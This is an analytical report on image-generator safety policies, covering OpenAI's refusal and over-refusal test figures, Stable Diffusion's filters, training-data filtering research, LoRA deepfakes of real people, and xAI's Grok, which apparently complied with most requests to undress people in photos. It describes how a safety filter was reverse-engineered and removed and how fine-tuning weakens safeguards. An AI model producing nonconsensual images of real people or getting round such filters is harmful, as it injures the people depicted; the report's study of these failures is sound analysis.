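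OpenAI published test results with the launch, but they can't show how much looser the service had become. They compare GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 on demographic bias, but not on harmful images or over-refusals. They also apply the 2025 rules. A harmless picture of a politician would have counted as a failure in 2023 and as a success in 2025. The results do show how often the new system broke its own rules in adversarial tests, with all safeguards switched on:

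| Type of content | Unsafe results, human testers | Over-refusals, human testers | Unsafe results, automated tests | Over-refusals, automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 2.9% | 14.4% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Erotic | 2.1% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | 4.8% | 20.5% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | Only 25 prompts | Only 25 prompts | 2.3% | 5.2% |

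Both kinds of error were most common for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where OpenAI had just made its rules more permissive. The company acknowledged difficulty in separating harmful gore from documentary violence, and bullying from self-deprecating humour. As a result, even under a looser written policy, the safeguards still wrongly refused many requests near the edge of the rules, though few in ordinary use.

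### The growth in users

The launch was a commercial success. OpenAI reported in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour, compared with five days after its original launch in 2022. Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025) cited estimates from the research firm SensorTower that downloads of the ChatGPT app rose 11% from the week before, weekly active users 5% and in-app purchase revenue 6%. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily limited the feature.

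The looser rules can't be credited with all of this growth, because OpenAI released a much better model at the same time, one that could edit photos and write legible text. The most popular trend, redrawing pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, depended on OpenAI's decision to allow studio styles. It had little to do with most of the other changes (public figures, hateful symbols and physical traits). To measure the effect of the rules, OpenAI would have had to give two groups of users the same model with different filters.

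Still, the industry learned from the launch that an image generator could attract users very quickly, so companies had more to lose by annoying those users with refusals.

### The argument over fewer refusals

Jang makes a broader case than the commercial one, arguing that staff at an AI company can't foresee most of the ways people will use a new tool, so they should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create. OpenAI staff would ask whether better memes were worth having if someone could use them to hurt people. Jang came to see that question as flawed because staff had to justify small everyday benefits that many people enjoy, such as humour and personal connection, against hypothetical worst cases.

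Refusals also cause losses that, Jang argues, people tend to overlook. If a filter blocks an educational picture, the lesson that would have used it never happens, and no journalist reports it. A ban can also send a message of its own, as the refusals about weight and race did, or keep a symbol out of the discussions in which people learn why it is hateful.

The last argument is that companies learn from releasing their systems. Altman told The Washington Post in 2022 that "you have to learn from contact with reality", including how users break a system. Jang expected OpenAI to revise its rules after launch and saw this as the purpose of gradual release. Jang also anticipated the accusation that OpenAI was lowering its standards, and replied that more precise technical tools had made the looser rules possible.

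Critics had already attacked the argument that companies need to release products to learn how people will misuse them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Washington Post that OpenAI should ask whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. He said people could no longer claim to be in "the early days of the internet," when they couldn't foresee the harms. If a company can predict that people will use its product for harassment, it doesn't need to release the product to find out. Wael Abd-Almageed, of the University of Southern California, warned more generally that once people can't tell real pictures from fake ones, they may stop believing any of them.

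Critics can also object that an opt-out makes the person depicted do the work of learning that the list exists, applying to join it, and presumably doing the same with every other company. A celebrity may have staff for this. Jang's list is for anyone the model can depict, but it is unclear how it would help most private people, who appear in AI images because someone uploads their photo. Consent rules for uploads are also hard to enforce. When OpenAI introduced its rule in 2022, PetaPixel noted that it was unclear how the company would enforce it.

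OpenAI expected that users might find ways to bully people with pictures whose meaning only the victim would understand, and no filter can reliably catch such pictures. Blocking images of public figures also does not stop political deception. The Decoder pointed out in 2022 that a fake photo of invented children in a war zone could mislead people just as well.

Jang is right that refusals have downsides, and the argument is convincing for fictional violence or history lessons, where a picture rarely hurts an identifiable person. It is much weaker for pictures of real people, because the user gets the everyday benefits Jang describes while someone who never agreed to take part bears the harm. The best policy is probably looser than DALL-E 3's on satire and symbols, and stricter than an opt-out on realistic pictures of private people.

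### Competition with Google and the models of 2026

The next big competitive challenge after the March 2025 launch came from Google, which released an image model called Nano Banana in August. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Altman sent OpenAI staff a "code red" memo after Thanksgiving, and on 16 December the company released a new image model.

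OpenAI's response to Google's Nano Banana is probably the clearest documented case of the company reacting to a rival in image generation. *OpenAI releases new image model as it races to outpace Google's Nano Banana* (Goldman, 2025) describes changes in quality and convenience. The model was up to four times faster, followed instructions better and kept people's likenesses more consistent, and ChatGPT got a separate section for making images. Goldman does not report any loosening of the rules.

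One reason may be that Google was not attracting users by being more permissive. A company that loses users to a stricter rival with a better model has little reason to change its filters. When Yang and colleagues later tested both companies' editors on risky political images, Google's made about half as many of the requested edits as OpenAI's.

Competition over quality can also make safeguards stricter. A generator that preserves a person's likeness makes more convincing fakes, so each failure of the filter does more harm. In its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people. OpenAI therefore added to its existing protections.

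OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The standard version produced 685 pictures that broke the rules (22.0%), and the filters caught all but 27 of them. A slower "thinking" version, which reasons before it draws, broke the rules in 6.7% of its pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Its filters caught a smaller share of the violations, so about 99% of the final results were safe for both versions.

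OpenAI also shifted its safety evaluations from checking whether pictures matched a list of forbidden categories towards judging whether they are likely to cause real harm. This could let through more pictures that look alarming but hurt nobody, without any change to the usage policy. It could also catch harmful pictures that look innocent. The card gives no over-refusal rate, so readers can't tell which effect was larger.

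OpenAI followed with Images 2.5 in September 2026. Its low failure rates, compared with the 2.9% from 2025, don't establish that the safeguards had become much better, because results from different sets of tests may not be comparable. The September and April tests clearly aren't, since OpenAI gives Images 2.0 a failure rate of 1.64% in September, whereas the April results imply 0.9% for its standard version.

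The September card also lists religious satire among the categories that OpenAI "should" protect against. This is surprising because, at the 2025 launch, the company defended its rules on public figures partly as a way to allow satire. The card does not define which satire is a violation, so the category may be narrow. Even so, its inclusion gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's rules have moved steadily in one direction.

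### The adult-content plan

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. He told critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This sounded like Jang's argument that company staff should not be arbiters, applied here to sexual content.

OpenAI's plan for an adult chatbot feature doesn't seem to have covered images. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reports that the plan would have allowed explicit text conversations but kept the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video. OpenAI postponed the launch from December 2025 to early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company shelved the plan indefinitely in March after objections from staff, advisers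 and investors.

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. The opponents had practical worries. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time, and that the scandal over sexual images from xAI's Grok had alarmed investors. OpenAI's stated reason for pulling back was that it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

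Sexual images were still forbidden in the tests for Images 2.5 six months later. Demand for AI erotica was booming and users could get it elsewhere, so competition alone should have pushed OpenAI to offer it. The company evidently thought explicit images were too risky, even when it was willing to consider explicit text.

### Did competition cause the changes?

Sorting the main decisions by date gives competition a mixed record:

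| Date | OpenAI's decision | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Allows testers to share realistic faces of invented people | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion not yet open to the public |
| July 2022 | Starts inviting a million people | Midjourney has just opened |
| September 2022 | Allows edits to photos of real people and ends the waitlist | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion both available with fewer restrictions |
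| October 2023 | Strengthens the block on public figures | Both rivals still available |
| March 2025 | Allows public figures, some hateful symbols and edits to physical traits | Grok almost unrestricted; Gemini already making images in chat |
| December 2025 | Releases a faster, more precise model | Google gaining users with Nano Banana |

OpenAI's changes in September 2022 best fit the explanation that competition loosened its rules. Its rivals were new and less strict, and OpenAI relaxed the rules that set it apart from them. The clearest relaxation without a rival's launch just before it came in June 2022, and the 2023 change to training data also has a good explanation that doesn't involve competitors. In October 2023 and December 2025, OpenAI faced strong competition but did not respond by loosening its limits on what users could make.

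The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests two reasons, both missing from Jang's post, why OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025. One is Grok, whose image generator had almost no restrictions. The other is political pressure on AI companies in the United States to be "less woke". The subjects OpenAI chose fit the political explanation quite well. *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation* (2025) singles out public figures, hateful symbols and racial features, all of which come up in American arguments about free speech. OpenAI also tested whether the model gave historical figures such as America's founding fathers the wrong race, and Willison thought Google's embarrassing early mistakes with Gemini had inspired that test.

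Political pressure can't explain all of the loosening, though. OpenAI relaxed its rules on faces in 2022, well before the political climate changed. At the 2025 launch, it also loosened its rules on fictional violence, which is less politically charged.

Better classifiers are a more serious alternative explanation for the looser rules. The 2025 system used a model that could reason about a finished picture, whereas DALL-E 3 relied partly on lists of names. A list can catch a request for a picture of a president, but it can't tell a cartoon from a sexual deepfake. A better filter makes it safer to drop a blanket ban, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose to let people opt out. The company could have used the same filter to allow obvious cartoons of politicians while still requiring their consent for realistic pictures.

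User complaints are hard to separate from competition because ignoring them is riskier when users can switch to a rival. Some of the OpenAI users who asked to edit faces in 2022 would have asked even if Midjourney had never existed. Competition probably affected how quickly OpenAI acted on such complaints more than what people complained about.

A change of principle is also plausible. In 2022, Altman was defending release as a way to learn, and the reasons Jang gave in 2025 seem too detailed to be an excuse invented for the launch. Yet OpenAI gave up the adult-content plan when its drawbacks became clear, although the principle behind it had not changed. The company seems to act on its belief in user freedom when the risks are tolerable, so it is hard to distinguish that belief from a commercial calculation.

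These explanations can all be partly true. In the cost model, a looser rival raises *B*, the cost of a wrongful refusal. Greater political tolerance of offensive pictures lowers *H*, the cost of letting them through, and may also raise *B* if politicians attack companies for refusing. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes at any given level of strictness. All three would lead OpenAI to approve more requests, so we can't tell from the launch of a looser service which of them mattered most.

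OpenAI could test these explanations by running DALL-E 3's safeguards and GPT-4o's on the same requests and judging both by one standard. If the newer system approved more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, better classifiers would be enough to explain the change. If it also missed more harmful requests, OpenAI must have accepted extra risk for some other reason. Internal records could then show whether staff were discussing lost customers, political criticism or users' freedom when they chose the new rules. A record of complaints before and after each rival's launch would also help, especially if it showed that OpenAI had ignored a request for months and then granted it within weeks of a competitor doing so.

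Judging by the public evidence, competition probably led OpenAI to relax its rules sooner in September 2022 and contributed to its decision to relax them again in March 2025. But competition is a poor explanation for OpenAI's rules as a whole, since the company has kept its ban on sexual images even though looser services were available.

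## What open-weight releases do to everyone's safeguards

OpenAI can enforce its ban on sexual images because every request runs through its own computers. Stability AI gave up that control when it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* explains that people could run the model on an ordinary graphics card and retrain it to produce a particular style, a real person's likeness or pornography. Open releases also affect companies that keep their models closed, because users they refuse can switch to an open model.

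Stability AI included a separate classifier that examined each finished picture and replaced it with a black image if it detected nudity, according to CVPR Daily, a conference magazine. It could black out pictures from a prompt as innocent as "Asian woman". Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the classifier in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it was easy to bypass and that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence. Users who ran the model themselves could delete the classifier, because it was an extra step in the program.

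### Version 2.0 and the quick retreat

Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learns to draw the missing material well. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes founder Emad Mostaque's explanation to users: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual content.) A hosted service can allow pictures of children and nude pictures of adults, and check each request for attempts to combine the two. The developer of an open model can't enforce that check on other people's computers, so Mostaque wanted to leave one of the two out of the model.

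Stability AI started with LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images scraped from the web, and used a classifier to estimate the probability that each image was pornographic. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the description published with the model, gives a threshold of 0.1, meaning that Stability AI excluded any image with an estimated probability above 10%.

Users objected to the new version. Fortune (2022) reported accusations of censorship and noted that the version also made it harder to draw celebrities or copy particular artists. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, wrote that the filter had removed so many pictures of people that the model drew people worse, clothed or not.

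On 7 December, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a new version with "less restrictive dataset filtering". According to the model card for 2.1, Stability AI trained the smaller version for another 220,000 steps with the threshold at 0.98, and the larger one for 55,000 more steps at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98. A holiday photo with a score of 0.4 would have been excluded from the training data for 2.0 but included for 2.1.

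This reversal is about as good a natural experiment on user pressure as the history of image generators offers. The same company reversed the setting that users had complained about within weeks, which left little time for the law or the technology to change. The reversal is much weaker evidence of how the filter affected picture quality. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that turns a user's words into numbers the image model can use, and Mostaque blamed changes of this kind, not the filter, for the missing celebrities and artists. Version 2.1 also had more training, so its better pictures can't be attributed entirely to the looser filter.

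Stability AI's toughest competitor may have been its earlier model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. OpenAI could retire DALL-E 3, but Stability AI could not take back the copies of 1.5 on other people's computers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that more than two years later, people were still downloading 1.5 over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A stricter filter in 2.0 could therefore drive users away without preventing much harm, because anyone who wanted the forbidden images could keep using 1.5.

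### Stable Diffusion 3 and the human body

People argued about filtering again in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Users posted images it had generated of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. In a Hugging Face post titled *Girl lying on the grass*, DIOcheng complained that the new model could not draw this simple scene, although the older Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew it well.

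Many users blamed the removal of adult images. Stability AI had said in its research paper that it filtered explicit content before training. Justin Maier, the head of the model-sharing site Civitai, said the filtering was meant to protect Stability AI from liability, and that similar filtering had already made SDXL worse at generating bodies. 404 Media could not confirm this explanation, and Stability AI did not answer its questions.

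The company later offered a different explanation. Its chief technology officer, Hanno Basse, told VentureBeat that several "model and dataset choices" made for a version with 8 billion parameters had not suited the much smaller Medium. Those dataset choices could include too broad a filter, so his explanation doesn't rule out the users' theory. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* reports weaknesses with certain poses and with words that were rare in the training data. Either a filter that removed unusual poses or a small model's limited capacity could cause this.

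It is unclear how many users left because of the filter. Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 because of its licence. Maier feared the licence would let a future owner of Stability AI demand fees or force people to take down their altered models. Stability AI clarified that companies with annual revenue under $1 million could use the model for free. In October it released version 3.5 and admitted that version 3 Medium had not fully met the company's standards or users' expectations, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024).

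Stability AI tightened its written rules in 2025. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July, prohibits content relating to sexual acts, even when people run the model on their own machines. The penalty it mentions is losing access to Stability AI's products and services, which would have little effect on someone who already has the weights. The policy may not cover the older models, because its clause on self-hosting names three licences and the model card for Stable Diffusion 2.0 lists a different one.

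The policy did affect businesses. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) told users that the site would withdraw Stability AI's core models from its online generator. Civitai is easy to find and has something to lose in a lawsuit, unlike an anonymous user who has downloaded a model.

### Does filtering make pictures worse?

To test whether filtering spoiled Stable Diffusion 3, Stability AI would have to train the same model twice, with and without the adult images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *No Safe Dose*, training a different image generator, with 1.2 billion parameters, several times and changing only the training images. They started with 7.94 million images. An automated tool called LlavaGuard had labelled 1.2% of these unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. They removed all the unsafe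 images for one run and added extra copies of them for others.

Each finished model then generated 10,000 pictures. The researchers also fine-tuned the models by training them further on a small set of about 3,000 attractive pictures that four automated judges had all labelled safe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Outputs judged unsafe | Outputs judged unsafe after fine-tuning | Distance from real photos (lower is better) |
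|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 27.7 |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into the full collection and 26.2% when mixed into a collection of 1 million.

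Filtering barely changed FID, the distance in the last column, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. It also barely changed the scores for how well pictures matched their captions and how much people would probably like them.

This is good evidence that developers can filter unsafe images without losing quality, but much weaker evidence against the complaint that filtering makes models draw bodies badly. The quality scores are averages over everyday scenes, and a model could keep a good average while failing to draw people lying on grass. The model also trained on synthetic images from FLUX and Midjourney, so it could learn anatomy from the output of generators that could already draw people.

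The breadth of the filter probably explains much of the disagreement. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of the images, whereas Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter excluded anything with more than a slight chance of being pornographic. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* shows that a broad filter can also degrade images of other subjects. Models trained without pictures of children became worse at drawing playgrounds and young women.

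Even thorough filtering of the training data does not make a model safe. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of the four judges had flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. The model could apparently combine harmless things it had learned into something harmful, as Mostaque had feared. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings helped more, reducing the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

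The most discouraging result for developers of open models is that fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised the cleanest model's unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, more than it raised that of the other models in the table. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model better at drawing in general, including harmful things. Filtering still helped, since the cleanest model remained the safest after fine-tuning. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model only to get prettier pictures may weaken a safeguard without knowing it.

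These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because 90% of the test prompts were designed to elicit unsafe pictures. With the other 10%, about 1% of the output was unsafe, regardless of how much of the training data was unsafe. The measured rates also depend partly on the judge. Some of the same researchers built LlavaGuard, and with the other three judges, the cleanest model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. By all four judges' ratings, that model was safer than the models trained on 1.2% and 5% unsafe images.

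Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided some of the computing power. The company has an interest in showing that safety doesn't harm quality, but not in showing how easily fine-tuning weakens safeguards. The researchers have made their trained models and generated images available to others, who can check both results.

#### The trend across 17 models

The same paper tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of output that LlavaGuard judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rank correlation between release date and the unsafe share was 0.58. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 1.5% of the time.

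The rate could rise even if developers' precautions stayed the same, because a better model draws everything more convincingly, including violence. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that competition made developers careless. It also varied by type of content, with hate and self-harm rising most steeply and nudity staying flat. Friedrich and colleagues think this is because developers filter sexual images specifically and pay less attention to the rest. The cost model would predict that too, since a sexual deepfake is more likely than a gory picture to get a developer sued.

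### What current developers promise

Black Forest Labs, whose team includes people who developed Stable Diffusion, released its first FLUX model in August 2024. It is a useful example of current practice because it describes its safeguards in unusual detail. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company says it filters pornography and known CSAM from its training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress dangerous combinations, such as undressing a person in an uploaded photo. It also supplies filters for people who run the model and asks websites to take down altered versions that break its rules.

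Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside testing firm, to attack its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery. Human reviewers judged the results. In these tests, the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The extra fine-tuning had removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions.

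The differences are large, but the company published the failure rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If that model's rate is very high, one tenth of it could still be high. More importantly, Cinder did not test what happens after someone fine-tunes the model. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder. That is plausible, but *No Safe Dose* reports results that give reason to test it. Outsiders can't check the training filter either. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources and no training code for FLUX.2.

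The licence adds legal obligations. To download the largest FLUX.2 model from the official page, users must share contact details and agree to Black Forest Labs' terms, which allow only non-commercial use. The company also says the licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters. It released the smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such requirement, and states in its model card that nothing in the card restricts that licence. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page for one of these small models, NVIDIA tells users to add their own filters, monitoring and access controls. That advice is sensible for a business, but someone who downloaded the model to make fake nudes will ignore it.

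Alibaba's Qwen-Image is the clearest example of the gap between a company's hosted and open products. Yang and colleagues found that the hosted editor blocked most requests involving unsafe sexual images, while the downloadable version blocked none. Alibaba probably had a working filter and used it only where its own service was at risk.

Commercial reasons also affect which models a company releases with open weights. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a small open-weight model in October and compared it with Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2, two rival open models. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offered a newer model in December through the company's API, with weights available to companies that buy a licence. movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the businesses that build on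 Black Forest Labs' technology. Free models attract developers who may later pay for the hosted ones, and a reputation for deepfakes could scare off business customers like Adobe and Microsoft.

Fine-tuning is the feature that makes open models attractive to those developers, and it is also the hardest to make safe. The October model supported it from the first day so that a shop could train the model to draw its own products, but someone else can use the same tools to train it to draw a classmate's face.

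### How altered versions spread

Most people who do this use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to it. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the altered model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two smaller tables that the user trains. A table *W* with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns holds 9 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they hold only 96,000. The correction therefore takes little compute to train and is small enough to share easily.

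Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured how often people use this method to imitate real people. On Civitai they found 34,439 altered models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths were LoRAs. Some makers needed as few as 20 photos of the person, and according to one tutorial, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory could produce results in 15 minutes. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

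The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 were designed to depict a real person, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of the people depicted, 96% were women.

The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By the end of the year, people had downloaded Flux models of real people from Civitai about 722,000 times. The equivalent Stable Diffusion models had 759,000 downloads, although Stable Diffusion came out two years earlier. Hawkins and colleagues think that Flux's better pictures and cheap customisation caused the rise. The timing fits, but Civitai's own growth could explain part of the rise.

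The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what people wanted the models for. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models had the tag "nude", but 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to understate their models' sexual purpose. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one person may never use a model and another may make thousands of images with it.

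This industry depends on a small number of people. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a celebrity model, and one of them had uploaded 975. Most people who downloaded these models didn't need to know how to train one, but they needed a website that hosted them. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, 404 Media found 5,000 that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. It found them by looking up the old Civitai pages in an archive. Someone who knew about the archive could do the same, but a casual visitor probably wouldn't.

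### Are strict closed services pointless?

If anyone can download a model and make fake nudes, it may seem pointless for OpenAI or Google to refuse. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the people they refuse then get the image elsewhere.

Let *r* be the share who do. A refusal then prevents only (1 − *r*) of the harm to other people, and the best threshold for blocking a request becomes

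(*B* + *U*)/(*B* + *U* + *H* + (1 − *r*)*E*)

In the earlier example, where a fake nude did $500 of harm to the person depicted, the best threshold was about 0.2% and the company's was 2.4%. If half the refused users got the picture elsewhere, the best threshold would rise only to 0.4%. It would reach 2.4% only if *r*, the share of refused users who get the picture elsewhere, were 92%. So when the harm is this large, the company should be stricter than it wants to be even if nine in ten refused users get the picture elsewhere.

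Open models also weaken the case against over-refusal, because an artist whose harmless request is refused can use one too, which reduces *U*. People who say that refusals achieve nothing because open models exist can't also say that refusals deprive artists of their work.

The value of *r* was probably low in 2022 and has probably risen since. The smallest FLUX.2 model needed about 13 GB of graphics memory, but the October 2026 model needs only 8 GB. On an RTX 4070, a common gaming card, it makes a picture in less than nine seconds. So hardware is becoming a weak barrier, although many people who use image generators have only a phone.

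Skill and convenience probably matter more. A user of an open model has to install software, choose among versions and often find a suitable LoRA. A determined stalker will do this, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate on impulse may give up after ChatGPT refuses. Websites that run open models remove most of these obstacles, but they have hosts and payment providers, and a court can identify them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers of pornographic and celebrity AI models were running out of easy places to host them.

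Still, the big services' safeguards haven't stopped the abuse. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. The survey doesn't show which tools the makers used or how many more deepfakes there would have been if ChatGPT had allowed them.

There is good evidence that users of open models turn to alternatives when a developer becomes stricter or releases a worse model. They stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5, took up Flux within months and re-uploaded models that Civitai had banned. Evidence that refusals push people from closed services to open ones is much weaker. OpenAI's image generators kept growing while it banned sexual images. Most of their users probably never wanted a forbidden picture, and the few who did could have left without visibly changing the total.

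If they did leave, the closed services would have less reason to be strict. In the earlier example of a million requests, the strict setting was cheaper if a harmful image cost the company more than $1.32. If half of the harmful requests went to open models instead, that figure would rise to about $2.64, and a company with an *H* of $2 would switch to the loose setting. Open models could therefore lead companies to loosen their safeguards by attracting the worst users, even if no ordinary customer left. Testing this would require companies to publish what share of their requests are harmful over time.

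Developers of open models use a version of the same argument when they decide what to release. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test its competitors partly to estimate how much risk FLUX.2 would add to what people could already download. That is a reasonable thing to estimate, and the company did far better than those competitors. But a less careful developer could release a model no safer than Hunyuan Image 3.0 and say that it added no risk. The comparison should also include what the new model makes easier. A model that is as safe as its rivals could still add harm if it is the first that can edit photos convincingly on a cheap laptop.

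## Grok and the pursuit of engagement

xAI runs Grok on its own computers, so it could have filtered requests as strictly as OpenAI or Google does. In 2025 it went the other way. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X, which became sister companies in March of that year, so a picture that someone requested from Grok could appear at once before X's whole audience. Former employees have since described a company that wanted people to spend more time with its chatbot and saw sexual material as a way to achieve this. Grok is therefore the best-documented case of a company loosening its image safeguards to grow. The evidence is much stronger on the hunt for users than on whether anyone decided to permit fake nudes of real people.

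### From image generation to an edit button

According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), Grok gained an image generator in August 2024 that ran on another company's model and worked only inside X. In December 2024, xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, and also offered it in a separate Grok app and website.

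In March 2025, xAI let people request pictures from @Grok, an account on X that replies when a user mentions it in a thread. About a month later, it began editing photos too. Pictures made in the app or in a private chat with Grok on X stay hidden unless the user shares them, but @Grok posts its pictures publicly, often directly under the original photo of the person. Users soon pointed out that it would undress women in photos. One post in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's February 2026 Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*.

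Grok Imagine replaced Aurora in July 2025 and kept people's faces closer to the original photo. In August, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reports. A coalition of consumer groups asked for an investigation that month, according to a link in a letter to regulators from Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation of America. A service that can edit photos, preserve faces and draw nudity can be used for nudification unless a filter blocks that combination. These abilities can be harmless separately, since accurate faces are useful for family photos and an invented nude depicts nobody in particular.

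On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's. The button opened the picture on Grok's website, and the user could then post the result on X. Someone who wanted to humiliate a stranger no longer had to save the photo or find an app. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told The Washington Post that no other image-altering service worked like this.

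### "User active seconds"

Musk left his US government role in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI's offices. In meeting after meeting, he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked with Grok.

A measure like this makes refusals look bad, because a user who is refused may leave within seconds, while one who gets the picture may ask for five more. It also counts time spent tormenting a classmate the same as time spent learning algebra, and leaves out the effect on the classmate. The measure therefore captures part of *B*, the loss from a wrongful refusal, and none of *H*, the damage from a harmful image.

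The clearest documents concern chat. The Washington Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website with instructions for Ani, a flirtatious anime character that xAI released in the summer of 2025. The code told Ani to act jealous and sexual, and instructions for other characters told them to revive any conversation that stalled. The code shows that xAI used sexual content to hold people's attention, but it does not cover image editing. For that, Siddiqui and colleagues rely mostly on people they do not name:

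| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual material | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| Musk promoted "user active seconds" | Two people |
| xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output | Three people |
| xAI had changed this rule by summer 2025 | Two people |
| A worker on the image generator could label AI nudes | That worker |
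| Grok obeyed about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | The same worker's estimate |
| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |

The Independent reports that the sources include at least seven anonymous former employees. Several give the same general account, but some details depend on one person's memory. The 90% figure, for instance, reflects the requests one worker happened to see.

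The change in labelling rules probably mattered more than it sounds. xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors", whose labels help to improve Grok's answers. Before the change, they skipped sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. A company cannot restore this kind of training safeguard overnight by adjusting a filter. Business Insider also found workers who had come across AI-generated CSAM.

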